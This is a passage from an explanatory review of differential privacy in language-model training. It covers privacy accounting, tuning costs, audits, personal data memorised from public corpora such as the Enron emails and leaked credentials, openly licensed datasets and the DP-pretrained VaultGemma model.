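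Repeated participation is also easy to miscount. In a run of four rounds, a person who joins once affects three blocks: their own round, the pair containing it, and the block of all four. Someone who joins in rounds 1 and 3 affects both single rounds, both pairs and the block of four, which contains their updates twice. The noise must be scaled to the square root of the summed squares of these effects, which is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 4) = 2.83 clipping norms. Counting the two appearances separately understates this as √6, or 2.45. The first published version of DP-FTRL left out this effect and was later corrected. After the correction, DP-FTRL still beat DP-SGD with sampling at large ε, but when training made many passes over the data, it took the lead at a higher ε than first reported.

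### Private text that is also in the public corpus

The two training runs that DP compares use the same public corpus. If a woman's phone number appears both in her messages and on a web page used for pretraining, the model may reproduce it from the web page in either run. Fine-tuning on her messages at ε = 1 limits what the model reveals about whether she typed the number in them, but it doesn't protect the copy on the web page.

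Private datasets used in experiments often overlap with public data. Exact-match searches reported in *SynBench* (2025), a benchmark for private text generation, found about half of one "private" training set, a collection of cancer abstracts, in a large public web corpus. They also found 9.5% of PsyTAR, a set of patients' reviews of psychiatric drugs, even though access to it is restricted. Private generation methods did unusually well on PsyTAR, possibly because private fine-tuning easily reinforces text that the generator has already seen.

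Removing exact duplicates would only partly help. Marek and colleagues privately fine-tuned Pythia on text it had been pretrained on and on held-out text from the same corpus. Their attacks detected both about equally well, so similarity to the pretraining text mattered more than whether the model had seen the same passages. The DP bound still applies to the private copy in both cases, but the leakage within that bound can vary considerably.

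### Choices made by looking at private results

Releasing an exact list of the 10,000 most common words in users' text has no finite ε, because adding one person's text can push a word onto the list and change the probability of an outcome from zero to one. The same is true of any choice made without noise after looking at results on the private data, such as which public dataset to use, how long to train or what learning rate to set.

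Researchers often leave tuning choices out of the stated privacy guarantee. Wang and colleagues tried up to six server learning rates and six device learning rates at each noise level, but their ε = 1.77 covers only a single run. They also compared several points at which to insert the public stage before choosing the halfway point. Chen and colleagues tuned their X-ray models on one disease and kept the settings for the other thirteen, which limited how many times they tuned on the data. However, all fourteen tasks use the same images, so the tuning used the same patients' data. For every disease, they also kept whichever of three pretrained versions scored highest on private validation images. A choice among three options reveals very little, but the guarantee does not formally cover the people in the validation set.

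Basic composition adds the ε of every run, so trying all 36 combinations at ε = 1.77 gives a total ε of about 64. Releasing only the winning model does not justify counting just one run. Let p be the probability that a run gives the worst possible result. The best of m runs is that bad only if all of them are, which has probability pᵐ. One person's data can change p by a factor of up to e^ε, and therefore pᵐ by a factor of up to e^(mε).

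Private selection avoids this by making the number of runs random. After each run, the developer stops with a fixed probability γ, then releases only the best model and keeps the number of runs secret. Suppose each run, including its scoring, satisfies ε-DP with δ = 0. Let p be the probability that a run gives a particular result y, and b the probability that it gives a better one. Summing over all possible numbers of runs, the probability of releasing y is

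γp / [(γ + (1 − γ)b) · (γ + (1 − γ)(b + p))].

One person can change p, b and b + p by a factor of at most e^ε each. The whole expression therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(3ε), so the privacy loss is 3ε however many runs the developer expects to make. For an average of 36 runs at ε = 1.77, that would be 5.3, compared with 64 if ε were added up over the runs.

DP-SGD has δ > 0, which complicates the analysis. The random search for mixtures gets its logarithmic growth in ε by drawing the number of runs from a Poisson distribution. Tuning still uses a substantial amount of privacy budget, so many developers try to avoid it. Yu and colleagues copied most of their settings from earlier work and tuned only the learning rate. A developer can also tune on public data or on DP synthetic text, which uses no additional privacy budget.

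### Batches that mix public and private examples

Adding public examples to a private batch does not change the privacy calculation if the developer keeps the two sources separate. For a batch with about B₁ private and exactly B₂ public examples, the update is

(Σ clipped private gradients + noise + Σ public gradients) / (B₁ + B₂).

When a batch mixes public and private examples, one private example can change the sum of the gradients by at most the clipping norm C, so the noise needs a standard deviation of σC, as in ordinary DP-SGD. The value of ε depends on σ, the number of steps and the probability that a private example enters a batch. The number of public examples affects ε only if it changes that probability. If a developer replaces a batch of 4,000 private examples with 1,000 private and 3,000 public ones, each private example is a quarter as likely to enter a batch, so ε falls. The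 private part of the signal also falls to a quarter, while the noise stays the same.

The calculation fails if the number of public examples depends on the private ones. Suppose a training program fills each batch up to 4,000 examples with public text, so that adding a private example displaces a public one. If C is 1 and the public gradient, which the program does not clip, has length 5, the sum can change by 6 instead of 1, and the noise is six times too small. Dividing by the actual batch size causes a similar error, and *Scalable DP-SGD* specifies dividing by the fixed target size instead. Layers such as batch normalisation also cause errors because they let the examples in a batch influence one another, so a private example can change the public gradients as well as its own.

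### What the DP-MixMin audit measured

An audit tests a privacy guarantee by attacking it. The auditor runs the algorithm many times, sometimes with a particular record in the data and sometimes without it, and tries to guess from the output which was the case. Let t be the share of runs with the record that the attack identifies correctly, and f the share of runs without it that the attack wrongly flags. DP requires t ≤ e^ε · f + δ, so

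ε ≥ ln((t − δ)/f).

To allow for chance, the auditor replaces t with a cautious low estimate and f with a cautious high one.

Chen and colleagues audited the step in which DP-MixMin learns its weights, using the 14 X-ray tasks and 2,000 runs for each test. They assumed an attacker who knew every private image except one and saw the released weights. The stated guarantee was ε = 1 with δ = 10⁻⁵. When the unknown record was a real image, the measured ε was 0 on every task. When it was an artificial record with the largest influence that clipping allows, the highest measured ε was 0.131. Without the noise, the measured ε reached 5.60.

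The figure of 5.60 is probably the largest value the test could produce. If half of the 2,000 runs contained the record and the attack never made a mistake, the usual 95% confidence limits would be 0.9963 for t and 0.0037 for f, and the natural logarithm of their ratio is 5.60. The leakage without noise could therefore be much larger.

The audit's figure of 0.131 is what one would expect from a correct implementation, but it does not show that DP-MixMin leaks less than its guarantee allows. The simplest algorithm that exactly uses up a guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ adds normally distributed noise once, and the outcomes that would reveal a leakage of 1 occur in only about one run in 6,000. With 2,000 runs and the same confidence limits, even the best possible attack on this algorithm would typically measure only about 0.12. By the same calculation, the true ε would have to exceed about 3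 before the audit typically gave a figure above 1.

If an audit measures a privacy loss above the stated ε, that is strong evidence that the proof or the code is wrong, and this audit would have caught missing noise. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) uses audits to study how far the leakage of shuffled training departs from the reported figures. A low measurement proves much less, because it is only a lower bound on the privacy loss. As Cummings and colleagues point out, the failure of one attack does not show how well the system would withstand another.

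Chen and colleagues' audit of DP-MixMin also did not cover the private fine-tuning, the choice of settings or the version that protects all of a person's emails. That version would be the most useful to test, because its guarantee depends on grouping every email under the right person before clipping.

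## When the public data is itself sensitive

Private fine-tuning does not protect people whose words are in the public corpus. If the pretrained model has memorised something about them, the fine-tuned model may repeat it.

### A phone number the guarantee does not cover

Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the problem with a real man they call Peter W., who gave his phone number in a report to the government. The report ended up on the web, and GPT-2 memorised the number. They then imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' chat messages at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻¹² and advertises the result as privacy-preserving. Peter types "The phone number of Peter W. is:" and the model completes it correctly, then adds his fax number, postal address and email address.

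The company has kept its promise. Suppose a model fine-tuned without Peter's messages would give out his number 60% of the time. At ε = 0.1, adding his messages can move that rate only to between 54% and 66%. Both versions of the model learned the number from the web, so even ε = 0 would leave the rate at 60%.

### The case against calling such models private

Tramèr and colleagues argue that the label "private" is misleading because people have not agreed to every use of data that is accessible online, and models still retain what they had memorised after fine-tuning.

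Peter posted his number himself so that readers of the report could reach him, but other people's data was online without their knowledge. GPT-2's training text included a transcript of several thousand chat messages about politics, whose writers probably did not know anyone had recorded them. A programmer also reportedly uploaded the key to a cryptocurrency wallet to the code-sharing site GitHub by mistake. The coding assistant Copilot memorised the key, and another user took money from the wallet.

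The Enron emails show how arbitrary the line between public and private can be. A US energy regulator released them while investigating the company, and, as Zhang and Mireshghallah point out in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026), the people in them did not consent. Two of the teams discussed earlier used the emails as the private text to protect, while the developers of GPT-J used them as ordinary public training data, and the model memorized some of them. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-J, prompted 5,000 times with an empty email header, produced 374 different email addresses from the Enron emails, on average over three runs. The count excludes made-up addresses that look real.

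Fine-tuning does not reliably remove such memories. In the GPT-J experiments of Ramesh and colleagues, private fine-tuning left the knowledge from pretraining largely intact. This is useful for encyclopedia facts, but there is no reason to expect phone numbers to be affected differently. Further training can even make memorized data easier to extract. Zhang and Mireshghallah used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train three models on 1,052 trivia questions that contained no email addresses. Before and after training, they asked each model for the addresses of 200 Enron employees, excluding addresses that follow an obvious pattern such as first name, dot, last name. They also asked each model to list the Enron addresses it had memorized.

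| Model | Addresses recalled from a name, before | After | Real addresses listed, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 5.0% | 0 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5.0% | 13.5% | 5 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.5% | 37.0% | 50 | 83 |

General knowledge scores and refusal rates changed little, so the usual pre-release checks would not have revealed the increase in recall. The "after" figures come from the point in training where recall peaked, which makes the increase look somewhat larger. The training used no clipping or noise, so it is unknown whether private fine-tuning would have the same effect.

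*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information* (2026) questions how much of the leakage in studies like these comes from memorization and how much from the model completing a pattern suggested by the prompt. That doubt is fair for older results but applies less here, because the request for a list named nobody, and none of the models ever produced the addresses that Zhang and Mireshghallah invented for 100 fictional employees.

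Many companies train on web text, but Tramèr and colleagues think the practice is worse when the company also calls the model privacy-preserving, because the label could damage trust in differential privacy. Someone in Peter's position would conclude that differential privacy does not work, and might then distrust it where it protects everyone's data, as in the US census. The public already finds DP hard to understand, and under this practice people must also keep track of two classes of their own data, one of them unprotected. How most people would read the label is an empirical question, and Tramèr and colleagues give their judgement without survey evidence.

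### Large models and the data people send to them

Their third objection is that public pretraining can reduce privacy for the people who use the finished model. It has helped most with very large models, which don't fit on a phone. Tramèr and colleagues compare two ways of reaching the same accuracy. Fine-tuning a large pretrained model with DP protects the training data, but users must then send their own text to a server. A small model fine-tuned without DP runs on the user's phone but may leak the training data. Large models are also too big for federated training, so the people who supply the private training text have to upload it as well.

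Their size comparison used MobileBERT, a language model designed for phones, which had about 25 million parameters, 100 to 10,000 times fewer than the models researchers were fine-tuning privately. The comparison is now dated because phones run much larger models, including the version of Gemini that corrects typing errors. Synthetic text also lets a large public model teach a small private one without access to any user's messages.

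For models that still need a server, companies are trying to make the server more trustworthy. Google presents its Private AI Compute service as bringing the privacy of on-device processing to the cloud. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announces a memory that persists across a person's devices. Such a service answers the objection only as far as its hardware and software can be trusted, and storing more on the server means a breach could expose more. DP limits what a trained model reveals about its training data, so it does not control who can read a user's request.

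### Replies to the objection

One reply is that the guarantee specifies exactly which data it covers. Google engineers who teach private fine-tuning are open about this scope. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) defines the goal as protecting specific fine-tuning datasets from extraction. Tramèr and colleagues agree that the guarantee is rigorous, so the dispute is over what to call the result. A developer could settle most of it by stating, for example, that users' messages have a guarantee of ε = 2 per person and that the model first learned from web text with no such guarantee.

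Another reply is that the public model would exist anyway. If a hospital downloads an open model and fine-tunes it privately on its notes, it adds no new web text to the model, and anyone who wants Peter's number can already ask the original. This argument is good for the hospital but weaker for a company that puts the model in front of millions of people who would never have downloaded it. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to doxing, in which someone gathers a person's scattered details and publishes them in one convenient place. Doxing does harm even if every detail was already accessible. The reply fails for developers who pretrain their own model on web text, as the keyboard and Stack Overflow teams did, although models that small probably memorise much less.

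The second reply's success depends on whether one judges a product by the risk it adds or by everything it might reveal. DP itself measures added risk, so a defender can claim some consistency. But Peter's complaint is about everything the product might reveal.

The remaining reply is that developers can choose better public data. How much that would help depends on how bad the present data is.

### What scans of public datasets have found

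*Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) describes the largest scan, which searched for passwords and access keys in every public dataset on Hugging Face, the main host for open training data. Ayrey's company, Truffle Security, which makes a tool for finding leaked keys, found 221,303 different credentials that still worked when it tested them, in 6,003 datasets. They included 8,557 keys to Google cloud projects, 8,594 database logins and 318 tokens that would let a stranger replace software that other people install from Docker Hub. One credential gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data, covering an estimated 3.7% of the world's population.

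Many of the other credentials were less serious. Most of the database names suggested tutorials and hobby projects, and the median size of one common type of database was 2.8 megabytes. The count also measures what is in the datasets, not what any model has memorised. But it leaves out keys that their owners had already cancelled, as well as all names, addresses and medical details.

One of the keys belonged to a Brazilian lending company. Someone pasted code containing it into a chatbot, and a public collection of chatbot conversations included the exchange. The key was then copied about 18 times into other datasets, and this repetition makes models more likely to memorise it.

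*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson et al., 2025) audits a random 0.1% of DataComp CommonPool for personal data. CommonPool contains 12.8 billion image-caption pairs from Common Crawl, a web archive that text corpora also draw on. The team found credit cards, passports, driving licences, social security numbers and children's birth certificates. They estimate that the full collection has at least 136,000 images of résumés belonging to people they could find online. They also estimate that the software CommonPool's creators used to blur faces missed faces in at least 100 million images. Because automatic detectors raised many false alarms, the team checked flagged samples by hand, and they treat their counts as lower bounds.

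Hong and colleagues also explain why developers can call such data public. Privacy laws in California and Oregon exempt "publicly available" information, although neither state's law treats everything on the internet as public. The European Union's data protection law covers essentially all personal data. Privacy law can therefore cover a corpus in one place but not in another. Hong and colleagues argue that lawmakers should narrow the exemption.

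Filtering removes only some of the personal data in public text, and developers sometimes rely on filtering that nobody did. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a language model, describes FineWeb-2, a web corpus of about three trillion tokens whose pipeline masks email addresses and public IP addresses but may leave names and phone numbers. According to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of another large model mask phone numbers in the text they collect themselves but use public datasets as distributed, on the grounds that the publishers already handle personal data. One of those datasets is FineWeb-2, so any phone numbers left in it would have gone into training.

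The sensitivity of public data matters most for developers who want public text similar to their private text. *Where Does the Signal Live* (2026), which describes a medical model, notes that medical pages in the model's web corpora may contain people's health information. The developers do not remove this information from the original text. A hospital that ranked web pages by similarity to its own notes would rank such pages highest. Choosing public text closer to the private text improves the model but makes it harder to claim that the chosen text needs no protection.

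### Openly licensed text

A developer can instead pretrain only on text whose owners have allowed anyone to use it. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest such collection, which has 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, program code and out-of-copyright books. Chen and colleagues used 16 parts of it as the public data for DP-MixMin.

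To test the dataset's quality, Kandpal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, on one trillion and two trillion tokens respectively. The one-trillion-token model beat models trained on unlicensed text with similar resources on more than half of the benchmarks, and did especially well on code and knowledge questions. It did worse on everyday reasoning tests such as HellaSwag. The researchers link this to a shortage of personal blogs, hobby pages and sports writing, which matter a great deal for HellaSwag. This gap is a problem for private training because informal writing is the closest thing on the web to what people type on their phones.

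The other drawback is the small amount of data. For the two-trillion-token run, the team went through the same mixture twice, using some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, was better on most tests. Other languages have far less open text. *The German Commons* (2025) describes the largest open collection of German, with about 155 billion tokens. German has plenty of text overall, so the shortage would be much worse for Swahili.

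A licence also doesn't settle the question Peter raised, because it gives the permission of the copyright owner, who is often not the person the text is about. US court decisions are in the public domain and name the people in the case. The Common Pile also contains 20 years of chat logs from the Ubuntu software community and many government documents, the sort of place where Peter's number first appeared. Kandpal and colleagues themselves say that an open licence does not mean the copyright owner had AI training in mind.

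They therefore removed phone numbers, email addresses and IP addresses before training Comma, by searching for strings in those formats. This would probably have caught Peter's number but not his postal address, and the filter they describe does not look for access keys. They distribute the Common Pile in a fairly raw form, so developers who download that version have to clean it themselves. Tramèr and colleagues cite Wikipedia as a lower-risk source because its editors curate it heavily, but it is small and its style is very different from that of text messages.

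### Text that people agree to share

Consent would answer the objection more directly than a licence, but it has to cover the actual risk. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of an application that asks users to share data "to help improve this product". Users may think they are sharing it with the company and not realise that a model could later repeat it to other users. Fewer people would agree after a clear explanation, and they would be less typical of everyone else. They can also consent only for themselves, although their messages contain other people's names, addresses and news.

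Opting out is easier for developers but protects people less. Hong and colleagues point out that people must first learn that their data is in a collection and then find it there. Since mid-2023, many more websites have blocked the programs that collect text for AI, but these blocks don't affect older copies of the web. CommonPool's links come from snapshots taken between 2014 and 2022, before many sites had objected.

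### Pretraining with privacy from the start

The remaining option is to treat the web text as private too, and add noise during pretraining. Google did this with VaultGemma, at ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. To form the sequences, Google sampled documents, then split the long ones and packed the short ones together. The same document could be sampled up to seven times, and the guarantee covers each copy separately. For a document sampled seven times, the standard group-privacy conversion gives ε = 14 and a δ of about one in 8,000.

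Training with DP lowered the model's scores. *VaultGemma* compares the model with Gemma 3 of the same size and with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 2019, neither of which was trained with DP. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. ARC has school science questions in an easy and a challenge set, PIQA tests practical common sense, and BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage.

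| Benchmark | VaultGemma | GPT-2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, challenge | 26.5 | 39.8 | 38.3 |
| ARC, easy | 51.8 | 51.1 | 71.3 |
| HellaSwag | 39.1 | 47.9 | 61.0 |
| PIQA | 68.0 | 70.5 | 77.4 |
| BoolQ | 62.0 | 61.8 | 68.8 |
| TriviaQA | 11.2 | 6.0 | 39.8 |

Google describes VaultGemma as about five years behind non-private models. This is slightly generous, since the model scores below GPT-2 on three of these six tests, is clearly ahead only on TriviaQA, and scores close to chance on ARC's challenge set.

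VaultGemma also gets more facts wrong than Gemma 2, which trained on the same mixture of data but has about twice as many parameters. In the article-writing test that Ramesh and colleagues also gave GPT-J, the real articles supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims on science topics and 50.3% of Gemma 2's. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although it was trained before these articles existed. VaultGemma had probably seen them, but it had no measurable advantage over GPT-2 on these topics. On recent AI products, VaultGemma scored 43.2% and GPT-2 scored 27.7%.

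The loss of facts follows from the guarantee. Google explains that VaultGemma essentially has not learned a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many. DP treats a phone number and a symptom of a rare disease the same way when each appears on only one page. To find how often a fact must appear, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of made-up places. Without noise, the pretrained model learned a fact that appeared once in each of 15 passes over the data. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times in each pass, and at ε = 13 or below the model did not learn even those. The experiment used only five facts at each frequency, and the thresholds would be very different for trillions of tokens, but stronger privacy should still require more repetition.

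Protection also weakens when a secret appears in many training sequences. If the lending company's key appeared in 18 sequences, the standard conversion would give a δ above 1, which is no formal guarantee. Google's memorisation test gave reassuring results, but it would not rule out memorisation of the key. It prompted the model with 50 tokens of training text and checked whether the next 50 matched, allowing for small differences, so a model that had memorised a phone number but none of the text around it would pass.

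A developer who starts from VaultGemma has to fine-tune a weaker model with more noise. VaultGemma performed worst of the four models that Noor and colleagues fine-tuned privately. A hospital might accept a much weaker model if it had to promise that no part of the training could expose a patient. For most other uses, an ordinary open model with an honest description of its guarantee is probably more practical.

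DP pretraining does not deal with consent either. Google filtered some personal information out of VaultGemma's web text, but nobody asked the people who wrote the text for permission. The noise limits what the model can repeat about them. It would have prevented most of the harm to Peter if his number was on only a few pages.
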